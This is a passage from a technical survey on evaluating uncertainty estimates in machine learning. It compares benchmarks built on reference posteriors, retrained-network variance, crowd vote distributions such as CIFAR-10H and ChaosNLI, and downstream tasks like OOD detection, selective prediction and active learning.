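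Average correlations with posterior excess risk ranged from 0.16 to 0.69. For aleatoric uncertainty, where the target is the known noise variance, they ranged from 0.42 to 0.86. Two methods did best on both kinds of uncertainty together: a variational Gaussian process with a second Gaussian process for the noise level, and a version of SNGP that also predicts the noise.

An evidential network and direct epistemic uncertainty prediction (DEUP) did worst. DEUP trains a second network to predict the squared error of the first, then subtracts an estimate of the noise. The data had only one label per input, so Wizgall and colleagues could give DEUP only a single noise level for all inputs. Its epistemic estimate therefore includes differences in noise between inputs, which partly explains its low score.

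Every method's estimates agreed more closely with posterior variance than with posterior excess risk. This is expected, because most of the methods measure a spread of predictions, which doesn't include the error of the average prediction. Agreement with regret was weak throughout, but this is less informative, because even a method that predicts the posterior mean and gives the exact posterior variance at every input would get a low score. If the posterior is Gaussian, the method's regret equals this variance times the square of a standard Gaussian draw, and the logarithm of that square has a standard deviation of 2.2. If the logarithm of the posterior variance has a standard deviation of 1 across inputs, its correlation with the logarithm of the regret is only 0.41.

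The choice of target changed the level of the scores much more than the order of the methods. Wizgall and colleagues compared the rankings under the three targets using Kendall's W, which is 1 when all rankings are identical. They found a W of 0.93, which corresponds to an average Spearman correlation of about 0.9 between pairs of rankings. An evaluator who wanted only the best method would have reached much the same conclusion with any of the three targets.

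Deep ensembles were at a disadvantage in this comparison because their epistemic estimate is the variance of only ten predictions, which varies a good deal by chance. Wizgall and colleagues estimate that this alone limits the rank correlation to about 0.7, compared with 0.97 for the 128 passes they used for dropout. A similar calculation gives a limit of only about 0.5 for the usual five networks. This is a real drawback of small ensembles, but it gives little evidence about whether disagreement between networks is a good measure of uncertainty.

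The benchmark also helped explain why SNGP had a much higher correlation with posterior excess risk (0.65) than deep kernel learning (0.38). Both methods put a Gaussian process on top of a network's learned features, but deep kernel learning lacks SNGP's distance-preserving constraint on the hidden layers. Wizgall and colleagues added this constraint to eight other neural-network methods. The correlation rose by about 0.1 for four methods that use a single network, including the Laplace approximation and the evidential network. A stronger weight penalty gave at most half that gain. Deep ensembles and dropout did not improve, presumably because they rely on disagreement between predictions instead of distances between features.

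### Which methods the priors favour

Methods ranked better when the targets came from a prior like their own. Tree-based methods had an average rank of 9.0 (1 is best) on targets generated by trees and 12.8 on other targets. The advantage was smaller for Gaussian processes (4.0 against 4.6) and neural networks (9.1 against 9.8).

The overall ranking was still fairly stable, with a W of 0.81 across the three families of prior, 0.94 across noise patterns and 0.98 across the two placements of training data. The two leaders and an ordinary Gaussian process were the three best estimators of epistemic uncertainty for every family, and the same two methods were always the worst. Gaussian processes also came first on targets made of jumps, so their success can't be due only to a matching prior.

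However, the three families are less varied than they look. The neural-network prior gives smooth functions and would approach a Gaussian process if the hidden layer were wider. Wizgall and colleagues acknowledge that larger networks might have produced less smooth functions, but exact inference for them would have required too much computation. The tables also have at most 21 columns, so the distance between two rows is a useful guide to how similar their targets are, and the leading methods depend on such distances. Pixel distances are a much poorer guide to the content of a photograph, so these results are weak evidence about image classifiers.

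All the tasks are regression problems with Gaussian noise, and the reference posterior is computed with the noise variance known. The true aleatoric uncertainty at each input is therefore a fixed number. In classification, aleatoric uncertainty depends on the unknown label probabilities, so its target value would usually depend on the prior as well. It isn't clear that the methods that score best on these regression tasks would also score best on classification.

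### When two uncertainties rise together

The true aleatoric and epistemic uncertainties can be correlated. Noisy labels give less information about the function, so the posterior tends to be wider where the noise is greater. In the benchmark, true posterior variance and true noise variance had an average rank correlation of 0.42. Accurate estimates would therefore be correlated too, although researchers often want the two estimates to carry separate information and treat a high correlation between them as a sign of a failure called entanglement.

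Wizgall and colleagues therefore subtract the true correlation from the correlation between a method's two estimates. A positive result means the estimates are more entangled than they should be. The table shows how this excess depends on the definition of epistemic uncertainty.

| Method | Correlation between its two estimates | Excess, posterior excess risk | Excess, posterior variance | Excess, regret |
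|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential boosted trees | 1.00 | +0.71 | +0.58 | +0.85 |
| Evidential network | 0.57 | +0.35 | +0.15 | +0.44 |
| Variational Gaussian process | 0.51 | +0.21 | +0.09 | +0.38 |
| Dropout | 0.50 | +0.24 | +0.08 | +0.37 |
| SNGP | 0.46 | +0.17 | +0.04 | +0.32 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.40 | +0.20 | −0.02 | +0.28 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.36 | +0.10 | −0.07 | +0.22 |

The deep ensemble's estimates are too entangled under two of the definitions and not entangled enough under the third. Most of these methods try to estimate posterior variance, and under that definition the problem nearly disappears for all but a few methods. The table also shows that low entanglement is a poor guide to accuracy. The deep ensemble's estimates are less entangled than the variational Gaussian process's under every definition, but its epistemic estimates are less accurate.

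Evidential methods entangle epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty by construction. In the regression version, the epistemic estimate equals the aleatoric estimate divided by ν, one of the model's four outputs. The likelihood doesn't determine ν, because another output can compensate for a change in ν and leave the predictive distribution unchanged. For example, a total variance of 2.5 could be 0.5 aleatoric and 2 epistemic (ν = 0.25) or 2.4 aleatoric and 0.1 epistemic (ν = 24). Jürgens and colleagues found a similarly undetermined spread in classification. The usual penalty pushes ν down hardest where the labels are noisiest, which raises the epistemic estimate there.

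### Red wine and white wine

Wizgall and colleagues also tested whether detecting unfamiliar inputs ranks methods the same way as the benchmark. They used epistemic estimates from methods trained on the white-wine table, which lists 11 chemical measurements for each wine, to distinguish other white wines from red wines.

At first the two rankings agreed closely, with a W of 0.89 when the benchmark target was posterior excess risk. For two rankings, W equals (1 + Spearman's correlation)/2, so 0.5 means no association and 0.89 corresponds to a correlation of 0.78. But the task was easy. Red wines are chemically so different from white wines that their distance from the average white wine, adjusted for how the measurements vary together, gave an AUROC of 0.982, which no method exceeded.

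The researchers then selected red and white wines with the same distribution of distances, which left about 134 of each. W between the two rankings fell to 0.64 for posterior excess risk, 0.53 for regret and 0.49 for posterior variance. The next table compares several methods with the true posterior variance. The two right-hand columns and the top row use only tasks with a Gaussian-process prior, where the true variance has a formula.

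| Estimate | AUROC, all wines | AUROC, equal distances | Median for red divided by median for white, equal distances | Correlation with true variance, adjusted for distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True posterior variance | 0.986 | 0.643 | 1.36 | – |
| Deep ensemble | 0.968 | 0.666 | 1.49 | 0.37 |
| Ensemble on random subsamples | 0.960 | 0.639 | 1.30 | 0.43 |
| Gaussian process | 0.979 | 0.566 | 1.27 | 0.84 |
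| SNGP | 0.976 | 0.547 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Variational Gaussian process | 0.979 | 0.534 | 1.05 | 0.90 |

The selected red wines are no farther from the training data than the white ones, but their combinations of measurements are unusual, such as low sulfur dioxide with high acidity. Their true posterior variance is 36% higher. The ensembles' estimates were higher by a similar amount, while those of SNGP and the variational Gaussian process were barely higher or even lower. But both of these methods followed the true variance much more closely among the white wines.

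Wizgall and colleagues conclude that detection can't directly measure the quality of epistemic uncertainty, because the ranking depends on the kind of unfamiliar input. The results are also a reason not to rely on the benchmark ranking alone. On the Gaussian-process tasks, the deep ensemble's AUROC at equal distances was 0.645 and the true variance's was 0.643, so the ensemble's success at detection reflected a real increase in uncertainty that the benchmark's two leaders missed. The wine comparison used a single pair of datasets with few wines left after matching, and they offer it only as an illustration.

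### Retraining on many datasets

An evaluator who controls the data-generating process can also define epistemic uncertainty without a prior over functions. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Why machine learning models fail to fully capture epistemic uncertainty*, train the same kind of network many times on fresh datasets and use the familiar decomposition

expected squared error = noise variance + variance of the predictions + bias²

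The bias is the difference between the average prediction of all the retrained networks and the true function. Everything except the noise counts as epistemic. The variance has a procedural part, which comes from random starts and other randomness in training, and a data part, which comes from having one dataset instead of another. This decomposition extends the retraining reference that Jürgens and colleagues used to test evidential networks.

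Wizgall and colleagues object that such a reference averages over datasets the learner never saw. Suppose one dataset in five has no examples in some region. The average uncertainty there is the same for a learner whose dataset covers the region as for one whose dataset doesn't, although the second learner should be less sure.

Jiménez and colleagues used a curve that is hard to learn on one side. It goes through about six cycles between x = 0 and x = 0.1, where there are few examples and almost no noise, and is smooth near x = 1, where there are many examples and a lot of noise. Their reference is the variance of 200 networks, trained from 10 random starts on each of 20 datasets. The table compares this variance with the epistemic estimates of several methods and gives each method's average bias.

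| Method | Variance, 100 examples | Bias, 100 examples | Variance, 500 examples | Bias, 500 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained networks (reference) | 0.041 | 0.084 | 0.013 | 0.044 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.007 | 0.147 | 0.004 | 0.100 |
| Bootstrap ensemble | 0.006 | 0.125 | 0.003 | 0.085 |
| Variational inference | 0.079 | 0.127 | 0.009 | 0.097 |
| Laplace approximation | 4.211 | 0.133 | 0.487 | 0.115 |
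| HMC | 2.131 | 0.179 | 0.378 | 0.129 |

With 100 examples, the deep ensemble's estimate was about a sixth of the reference variance, and it left out the bias entirely. Jiménez and colleagues point out that the bias is often larger than the epistemic estimate. That compares a distance with a squared distance, but the ensemble's average squared bias must still be at least 0.147² = 0.022, three times its estimated variance.

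Networks that predict the noise level tend to include the missing bias in it. With enough data, the predicted noise variance approaches the true noise variance plus the squared error of the prediction. In the earlier example, suppose the true value is 2, the network predicts 3 and the noise variance is 0.5. The mean squared difference between the labels and the prediction is then 1.5, which the network learns as the noise variance. On the difficult side of the curve, more examples shrank the ensemble's epistemic estimate, but its predictions remained wrong and it still overestimated the noise.

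The HMC and Laplace approximation results don't fit the claim that common methods underestimate epistemic uncertainty. With 100 examples, their estimates were roughly 50 and 100 times the reference variance. Jiménez and colleagues regard the Bayesian estimates as more careful and realistic, which seems generous. Their HMC run took only 200 samples, and its noise estimates were also far too large, so it was probably a poor approximation to the posterior.

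They repeated the comparison on about 1.2 million New York taxi trips, predicting the logarithm of each trip's duration. They divided the training data into 100 separate subsets and trained five networks on each. The bias is unknown because nobody knows the true function, but the variance of the 500 networks averaged 0.0129, of which 0.0096 was procedural. A deep ensemble trained on 1% of the data gave 0.0083, which is closer to the procedural part than to the total, as expected, since its members differ only in the randomness of training.

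The bootstrap ensemble trained each member on a different sample of the data, 60% as large as the training set. If the missing part were due only to having one dataset, this should have restored some of it, but the ensemble's estimate was 0.0082. On the simulated curve, its estimate was also no higher than the deep ensemble's. The distinction between procedural and data variance is sound, but resampling one dataset evidently doesn't reproduce the variation between fresh datasets.

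### Where bias belongs

In *Evaluation methodology for disentangled uncertainty quantification on regression models*, Pasini, Arlotti and colleagues treat bias as aleatoric rather than epistemic, because collecting more data can't remove an error caused by the model's own assumptions. To evaluate estimates without knowing the true function, they remove most or all of the training data for one group of cases and test whether the epistemic estimate rises for that group relative to the aleatoric one.

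They applied the test to seven years of weekly industrial gas demand and to simulated series. Deep ensembles and dropout passed in almost every configuration, while an evidential network failed in almost every one. The test checks only the direction of a change, so an ensemble can pass even if its uncertainty estimate is a sixth of what it should be.

A deep ensemble that includes its bias in its noise estimate is wrong under Jiménez and colleagues' definition but right under Pasini and colleagues'. Jiménez and colleagues' stricter definition seems more useful to someone who could still change the model. If a network models a rapidly oscillating curve as noise, calling the error irreducible would discourage the user from trying a network that can fit the curve.

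## Repeated human labels as the reference

Real photographs and sentences don't come with known probabilities as simulated targets do, but an evaluator can estimate the probabilities for an input by asking many people to label it. If 35 of 50 people label a photograph "cat", the estimate of p*(cat|x) is 0.7. This treats the votes as independent draws from p*(y|x), which is reasonable if y means "the label a random person would choose" but may be wrong if y means what the photograph actually shows.

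### How researchers collected the votes

*Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (Peterson, Battleday and colleagues, 2019) introduced CIFAR-10H, a set of human labels for the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The researchers recruited 2,571 workers from an online marketplace, and each sorted 200 images into the ten classes. To check attention, they included an obvious image every 20 trials and removed the 14 workers who scored below 75% on these images. That left 511,400 labels, with 47 to 63 per image. They chose CIFAR-10 partly for its low resolution (images are only 32 pixels wide), because people rarely disagree about sharp photographs.

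Schmarje, Grossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Is one annotation enough?*, combined CIFAR-10H with nine other image datasets into a benchmark called DCIC. They reused existing votes, hired workers to add more, and generated one dataset of coloured circles and ellipses with deliberately ambiguous cases. The table shows five of the ten datasets.

| Dataset | What people judged | Images | Votes per image | Agreement with the majority (%) |
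|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H | Animals and vehicles | 10,000 | 51.1 | 95.4 |
| Plankton | Types of plankton | 12,280 | 24.4 | 93.3 |
| Benthic | Sea-floor plants and animals | 4,867 | 4.5 | 82.6 |
| Quality MRI | Quality of medical scans | 310 | 99.9 | 71.6 |
| Pig | Injuries to pigs' tails | 10,237 | 7.3 | 65.3 |

The agreement figures aren't strictly comparable, because having few votes exaggerates agreement. If two labels are equally likely, the majority label gets 69% of the votes on average when there are five votes, and 56% when there are 50.

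ChaosNLI covers natural language inference, in which people read a context and decide whether a statement about it is definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, collected 100 votes on each of 4,645 items. They chose 3,113 of these from two older datasets, SNLI and MNLI, taking items on which only three of five annotators had agreed. The other 1,532 ask which of two hypotheses better explains a pair of observations. Workers had to pass a test on easy items, and their later work included hidden check items.

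The new majority differed from the old one on 25% of the selected SNLI items and 32% of the MNLI items. Chance alone could produce such rates. If 70% of people prefer one of two labels and five voters split three to two, the majority will choose the other label 30% of the time.

APPA-REAL contains photographs of faces, each labeled with the person's real age and many people's guesses of that age. Paplhám and colleagues use it with CIFAR-10H and other DCIC datasets in their regret benchmark.

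### Sampling error

If a fraction p of people would choose a label, its share of m votes has a standard error of √(p(1−p)/m), which is 0.07 for p = 0.5 and m = 50. Even a unanimous vote leaves some doubt, because an image that 94% of people would call a cat gets 50 cat votes out of 50 almost 5% of the time.

Entropy computed from vote shares is too low on average. For example, if the true split is even, entropy is at its maximum, so any error in the shares lowers it.

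| Votes | Standard error of the share | Average estimated entropy (true value 1 bit) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.22 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 0.16 | 0.92 |
| 50 | 0.07 | 0.985 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.993 |

With C plausible labels and m votes, the average shortfall is about (C−1)/(2m) nats, where a nat is 1.44 bits. This is 0.13 bits for an image whose 50 votes are spread over all ten classes. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) proves a similar result for the Bayes error, the lowest error rate any classifier could achieve. For two classes, vote shares never overestimate it on average. The bias shrinks quickly with more votes on clear images but slowly on evenly split ones.

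The entropy shortfall also equals the average KL divergence from the vote shares to the true shares. *Soft Label Memorization-Generalization for Natural Language Inference* (2017) drew subsets from 1,000 votes per item and concluded that about 20 votes give a good estimate of the distribution. By the formula above, 20 votes over three labels leave an average divergence of about 0.05 nats. Whether that is good enough depends on how similar the models being compared are.

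Sampling error raises every model's average KL divergence by the same expected amount, so this increase cancels on average when an evaluator compares two models on the same inputs. Dai and colleagues warn that the remaining noise can still hide small differences between similar models. In the earlier example, telling a correct forecast of 0.7 from a forecast of 0.75 took about 1,300 labels. These could be 50 votes on each of 26 images if the forecasts differ in this way on every image, but a single image would need all 1,300. Telling 0.7 from 0.725 would take about 5,300.

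With a fixed budget, labeling many inputs once is usually a better way to find which of two models is better on average than labeling a few inputs many times. Repeated labels are more useful for judging predictions on individual inputs.

### What disagreement means

Schmarje and colleagues list mistakes, poor images, imprecise instructions and differing interpretations as causes of disagreement. They use "noisy" and "ambiguous" as synonyms because they often can't tell these causes apart.

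Inattention can make a clear image look ambiguous. Suppose everyone recognizes a photograph of a cat but picks one of the ten classes at random on 5% of trials. "Cat" then gets 95.5% of the votes, and the entropy of the votes is 0.41 bits. Attention checks like those for CIFAR-10H wouldn't remove these people, since even someone who clicked at random on a fifth of trials would score 82% on average, above the 75% threshold.

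ChaosNLI had stricter screening, but some errors remained. More than 95% of earlier annotators had agreed on each of its check items, yet the new workers' accuracy on these items levelled off at about 92%, so a 92-to-8 split on an ordinary item is weak evidence of real disagreement. Other splits are hard to explain by carelessness. For example, when 100 people were told that a person is gliding with a huge parachute, 50 accepted that the person "is falling to safety" and 50 chose "neither".

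Votes also depend on the question asked. For the DCIC benchmark, Schmarje and colleagues derived two datasets from volunteers' tags on photographs of plants. Agreement was 88.6% in the dataset that kept only the volunteers who had given an image exactly one of six tags, and 66.5% in the dataset that allowed several tags per person.

In *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator* (2022), people assigned class probabilities to CIFAR-10 images instead of single labels. The class they rated most probable matched the CIFAR-10 label about 84% of the time. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 95% agreement in CIFAR-10H, because the two measure agreement with different labels and the images may not have been equally hard.

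The reference also depends on who votes. Nie and colleagues gave 200 items from each part of ChaosNLI to 100 new people. The KL divergence between their votes and those of the original annotators was about 0.04 nats, compared with roughly 0.02 expected by chance for three labels. The two groups therefore probably differed a little, even though both came from the same marketplace. A more different population might disagree much more. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, caution that one population's votes can't be universally correct and may mix several groups. If 90% of specialists and 50% of students see a fracture on a scan, a panel with equal numbers of each gives 70%, which describes neither group.

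### Calibration to the majority label

Evaluators often reduce the votes to a majority label and compute calibration error against it. Baan and colleagues argue that this is problematic in theory when people disagree. They consider an "oracle" that predicts the exact vote shares for every item. Its top label always matches the majority, so its accuracy is 100%. But its average confidence on the SNLI part of ChaosNLI is only about 75%, which gives it an expected calibration error of 0.25.

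| Model | ECE against the majority label | Average total variation from the votes |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 0.25 | 0 |
| RoBERTa, a language model | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| RoBERTa with temperature scaling | 0.03 | 0.22 |

Temperature scaling makes all of a model's predictions less confident by the same rule. It removed most of RoBERTa's calibration error but brought its predictions only slightly closer to the votes. Some badly wrong predictions improved, while some that had matched the votes got worse.

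The majority label is meaningful, but predicting it is a different task from predicting one person's label. Suppose 62% of people would choose a particular label. The probability that a random person chooses it is 0.62, while the probability that it wins a majority of 100 votes is about 0.99. A model that reports 0.62 is therefore correct about a random person's choice but underconfident about the majority label. Scoring the oracle against one randomly drawn vote per item, instead of the majority, would remove the apparent miscalibration.

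Baan and colleagues propose the total variation distance between the model's prediction and the votes as a replacement, and call it a proper scoring rule. It is proper when the true shares are known, but not when each item has few votes. If an item has one vote and a label's true share is 0.7, a model that reports 0.7 has an expected distance of 0.42, while a model that is certain of that label gets a better score of 0.30. The problem is minor with 100 votes per item, as in ChaosNLI.

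*Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (Kohli, 2026) accepts the criticism of majority labels and shows how much the reference affects a comparison of training methods. Kohli trained the same language model on majority labels, on vote shares, and on smoothed majority labels. Label smoothing takes a fixed fraction α of each majority label's probability and spreads it evenly over all classes. The last column gives the correlation between the entropy of the model's predictions and the entropy of the votes.

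| Training labels | ECE against the majority label | KL divergence from the votes | Entropy correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 0.036 | 0.226 | 0.487 |
| Smoothing, α = 0.05 | 0.047 | 0.199 | 0.489 |
| Smoothing, α = 0.1 | 0.049 | 0.182 | 0.487 |
| Smoothing, α = 0.2 | 0.077 | 0.175 | 0.483 |
| Smoothing, α = 0.3 | 0.099 | 0.177 | 0.460 |
| Smoothing, α = 0.5 | 0.201 | 0.201 | 0.446 |
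| Vote shares | 0.098 | 0.136 | 0.643 |

Training on majority labels ranks first by ECE and last by KL divergence. Across the seven methods, the Spearman correlation between these two rankings is −0.36. Smoothing brings predictions closer to the votes on average, but it doesn't help the model identify which items people disagree on.

Using votes as the reference favours a model trained on votes, and that model was also trained to minimise KL divergence. But the conclusions held when Kohli trained on 80 people's votes and tested against the other 20 people's. When he varied the number of training votes per item, about ten gave most of the improvement in KL divergence, while 20 to 50 were needed for entropy correlation.

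### Votes and facts

Peterson and colleagues argue that human votes approximate p*(y|x) better than a single label does. In support, they found that networks trained on the votes predicted the original CIFAR-10 labels better than networks trained on those labels for the same images. Average accuracy rose from 83.5% to 84.5%, and log loss fell from 0.7 to 0.5. The votes evidently carry information about what the images show, but that doesn't make the share of votes for a label the probability that the label is correct.

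Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022), in *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*, found a case where the two clearly differ. They split the CIFAR-10 classes into two groups, such as animals and artifacts, and used the CIFAR-10H votes to estimate the Bayes error, the lowest error any classifier could achieve. A Vision Transformer, an image classifier, had a lower error than this estimate in all four groupings they tried. Its error was also below the estimate on a newly collected test set, so overfitting to the original test images didn't fully explain the result.

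Their explanation is that the original classes came from the search terms used to find the full-size images, while the CIFAR-10H voters saw only the shrunken versions. The votes therefore overstate the uncertainty of the original labels. When Ishida and colleagues instead scored the classifier on labels drawn at random from the votes, its error was about equal to the estimated minimum or slightly above it.

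The same thing could happen in medicine. Suppose a hospital has 100 scans with subtle fractures or similar-looking marks, and 60% of readers see a fracture in each. One model gives every scan a 0.95 probability of fracture, and later examinations confirm a fracture in 95 of them. A second model gives every scan a probability of 0.60, matching the readers.

| Forecast of fracture | KL divergence from the readers' votes (bits) | Log loss on the confirmed diagnoses (bits) |
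|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.29 |
| 0.60 | 0 | 0.77 |

The first model is badly overconfident when measured against the votes but perfectly calibrated against the diagnoses. The second is perfectly calibrated against the votes but severely underconfident against the diagnoses. A hospital should use the first model to predict the diagnosis and the second to predict which scans its readers will disagree on.

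Confirmed answers can sometimes correct the votes. Ushio and colleagues use one confirmed label per input to fit a rising curve from vote share to the frequency of the confirmed label. In the fracture example, the curve would map a vote share of 0.60 to a frequency of 0.95. They prove that this gives a consistent estimate of the Bayes error if vote shares rank the inputs correctly by probability. The condition fails if readers systematically miss one kind of fracture.

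### Regret, but not a posterior

Once a predictor is fixed, votes also give an estimate of its regret at each input. Under squared loss, the squared difference between the forecast and the vote share overestimates the regret on average. If the true share is 0.7 and the forecast is 0.75, the regret is 0.0025, but the average estimate from 50 votes is 0.0067. Averaging the earlier paired-label estimate over all pairs of votes removes this bias. With 50 votes, though, the estimate for one image still has a standard deviation of about 0.009, more than three times the regret.

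Human votes can't provide a reference posterior, however many people vote, because a posterior depends on a prior as well as on data. In the coin example from the first section, a million more tosses would let us measure both analysts' regret, but wouldn't determine which analyst's posterior after four tosses should be the reference. Votes can still be used to test whether a model's reported spread matches the variation in p* across a group of inputs, as in the paired-label and higher-order checks described earlier.

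## Detection, abstention and active learning as stand-ins

Evaluators can't measure a network's regret on ordinary datasets, so they usually test whether its epistemic estimates are useful. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty*, describe downstream tasks as the general way to judge these estimates. If a network abstains on its most uncertain inputs, it should make fewer errors on the rest. Its uncertainty should be higher on inputs from an unfamiliar source. Training it on labels for uncertain inputs should improve it more than training it on labels for random ones. These expectations are all reasonable, but they concern different quantities.

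### What each task rewards

Paplhám and colleagues set out the score that would solve each task perfectly and added a task for regret itself.

| Task | What the evaluator needs | Performance measure | Optimal score for an input x |
|---|---|---|---|
| OOD detection | Unlabelled inputs from the training source and another source | AUROC | Density ratio, p_ood(x)/p_id(x) |
| Selective prediction | Labelled test inputs | Average loss on accepted inputs, over all acceptance rates | Total risk at x |
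| Active learning | A small labelled set, a pool of unlabelled inputs and a way to get labels | Average accuracy of the retrained networks | Expected error reduction from labelling x |
| Regret task | Test inputs with known label probabilities | Average regret on accepted inputs, over all acceptance rates | Regret at x |

For OOD detection, the Neyman–Pearson lemma shows that no score separates two sources better than the ratio of their densities. This ratio doesn't involve the labels, so shuffling all the training labels would ruin the classifier but leave the best possible detector unchanged. More training data reduces regret but doesn't change the ratio. The ratio also depends on which foreign source the evaluator picks, whereas the classifier's uncertainty about an image doesn't. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, warn that AUROC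 therefore mixes the quality of an uncertainty measure with the kind of unfamiliarity in the test.

For selective prediction, Hofman and colleagues prove that the best policy is to accept inputs in order of increasing expected loss. The learner's own estimate of that loss is its total uncertainty, measured with the same loss as the task. The order can depend on which loss is used. Suppose a network gives one image the class probabilities 0.5 and 0.5, and another 0.55, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.15. If these probabilities are right, the first image has the higher chance of an error (0.5 against 0.45), but the second has the higher expected log loss (1.71 bits against 1). Aleatoric uncertainty is part of the risk under either loss, so they call it "somewhat questionable" to judge epistemic uncertainty estimates on this task.

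Regret leaves out the unavoidable part of the risk. If people split evenly between cat and dog on an image, and a network predicts exactly that split, its risk under log loss is 1 bit and its regret is zero. If everyone sees a cat in another image, but the network gives "cat" a probability of only 0.55, its risk and regret are both 0.86 bits. Selective prediction should reject the ambiguous image first, while the regret task should reject the clear one first.

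In active learning, a label is worth as much as it improves the retrained network over all future inputs:

expected error reduction = average regret now − expected average regret after retraining with the new label

The case with the highest regret is not always the best one to label next. Suppose two coins have each landed heads twice in three tosses, so an analyst with a uniform prior forecasts a 0.6 probability of heads for both. The true probability is 0.9 for coin A and 0.8 for coin B, so the regrets under squared loss are 0.09 and 0.04. One more toss would reduce the regret by an average of 0.025 for A and 0.008 for B. But if A makes up 5% of future cases and B makes up 50%, tossing A lowers the average regret across those cases by 0.0013 and tossing B lowers it by 0.0039. Coin B is therefore the better one to toss, although its regret is less than half of A's. High regret can also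 come from an error that no label would fix, as with the earlier analyst who fitted a straight line to a curve.

Active learning and regret are exactly linked in one case. If a Bayesian learner wants to learn as much as possible about its parameters from a single label, the best choice is the label that has the highest mutual information with those parameters. That mutual information is also the log-loss regret the learner expects. This holds only for one label at a time, because the 1,000 inputs with the highest mutual information could be near-duplicates whose labels would provide mostly the same information.

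### Five objectives on one curve

Paplhám and colleagues built a one-dimensional regression problem in which every optimal score has a formula and the inputs lie between 0.01 and 1. The true function oscillates quickly at the left end, where noise is low, and the noise grows towards the right. Around x = 0.4, they reduced the density of training inputs to 2% of normal. They drew 50 training points and fitted a Bayesian linear regression that can represent the true function exactly, so none of the regret comes from the wrong kind of model. Future inputs are spread evenly over the range.

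They then picked the 20% of future inputs with the highest score for each objective. Selective prediction rejects inputs on the noisy right side, the regret task rejects regions where the fitted curve is wrong, and OOD detection flags regions with few training points. Active learning counts as two objectives here because reducing error and gaining information about the parameters lead to different choices.

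The sets for selective prediction and regret share about 41% of their inputs. Selective prediction shares at most 2% with OOD detection or either kind of active learning, compared with the 20% expected for two random sets. No other pair shares more than about 52%. All the scores here are exact, so better estimation can't remove the conflict between objectives. But Paplhám and colleagues designed the curve to separate these regions, so the example doesn't show how often such conflicts occur in practice.

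### Fourteen methods on data with repeated labels

Paplhám and colleagues tested fourteen methods on CIFAR-10H, eight other DCIC datasets and the APPA-REAL face photographs to see whether the tasks also disagree on real images, using the human votes as p*(y|x). They trained 1,050 networks, plus almost 22,000 more for active learning.

The regret task computes the average regret on the inputs with the lowest epistemic estimates, at every acceptance rate. A network with less regret overall would get a better result even if its estimates ordered the inputs poorly, so the result is rescaled for each network. A score of 0 means the estimates order the inputs perfectly by that network's own regret, and 1 means the ordering is random.

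The table shows the Spearman correlation between the ranking of methods on the regret task and their ranking on each of the other tasks. Near-OOD images resemble the training images more than far-OOD images do. The last column compares regret rankings from networks trained with different random seeds.

| Dataset | Near-OOD detection | Far-OOD detection | Active learning | Selective prediction | Regret, another seed |
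|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| DCIC (median) | – | 0.21 | −0.06 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| APPA-REAL | 0.64 | 0.47 | −0.08 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

On CIFAR-10H, a method's success at detection or active learning is a poor guide to how well it identifies regret. With only fourteen methods, the true value behind a correlation of 0.18 could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.65. But variation between seeds can't explain the disagreement, because the regret ranking barely changes across seeds.

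The next table gives the ranks of six methods on CIFAR-10H, where 1 is best.

| Method | Near OOD | Far OOD | Active learning | Selective prediction, log loss | Regret, log loss | Regret, Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 1 | 2 | 1 | 7 | 8 | 4 |
| Laplace approximation | 4 | 3 | 8 | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| Evidential network | 5 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 13 |
| Dropout | 8 | 8 | 5 | 10 | 10 | 8 |
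| Variational inference | 9 | 13 | 14 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| SNGP | 12 | 11 | 10 | 6 | 3 | 11 |

The evidential network comes first on log-loss regret because it ranks its errors well, but those errors are large. It has the highest regret of all fourteen methods. Before rescaling, its average regret on accepted images is 0.81 nats, compared with 0.14 for the deep ensemble, so someone choosing a network to deploy would probably prefer the ensemble. The evidential network also hasn't separated epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty, since its estimates of the two order the images almost identically (rank correlation 0.999).

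The ranking also depends on the loss. On CIFAR-10H, regret rankings under log loss, the Brier score and classification error have pairwise correlations of only 0.25 to 0.44. For instance, a network that gives "cat" a probability of 0.55 when the true probability is 0.9 has substantial regret under log loss but none under classification error, because it still picks the most probable class.

Selective prediction agrees closely with the regret task on CIFAR-10H because regret makes up 69% of the average network's risk there. Regret and risk rank the images almost identically, with a correlation of 0.99, so a score that identifies one will identify the other. Training the DCIC networks on vote shares instead of single labels brought their predictions closer to the votes, so regret made up less of the remaining risk. On one set of plant photographs, regret was only 23% of the risk after this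 training, and the correlation between the two rankings fell to 0.25.

### Choosing labels by the true regret

Paplhám and colleagues showed that inaccuracy in current estimates of regret cannot be the only cause of the poor match with active learning. They did this by using the true regret, calculated from the votes, to choose which images to label next.

On seven DCIC datasets, selecting examples by their true regret was no better than selecting them at random. When each new label was a full set of vote shares, the difference in average accuracy over the rounds, relative to random selection, ranged from −2.8% to +1.4%. When each was only the majority label, the difference ranged from −7.4% to +0.5%, and true regret did worse than random selection with every seed on six of the seven datasets. Ordinary scores from the same network, such as the entropy of its prediction, did better than true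 regret in 79 of 81 comparisons.

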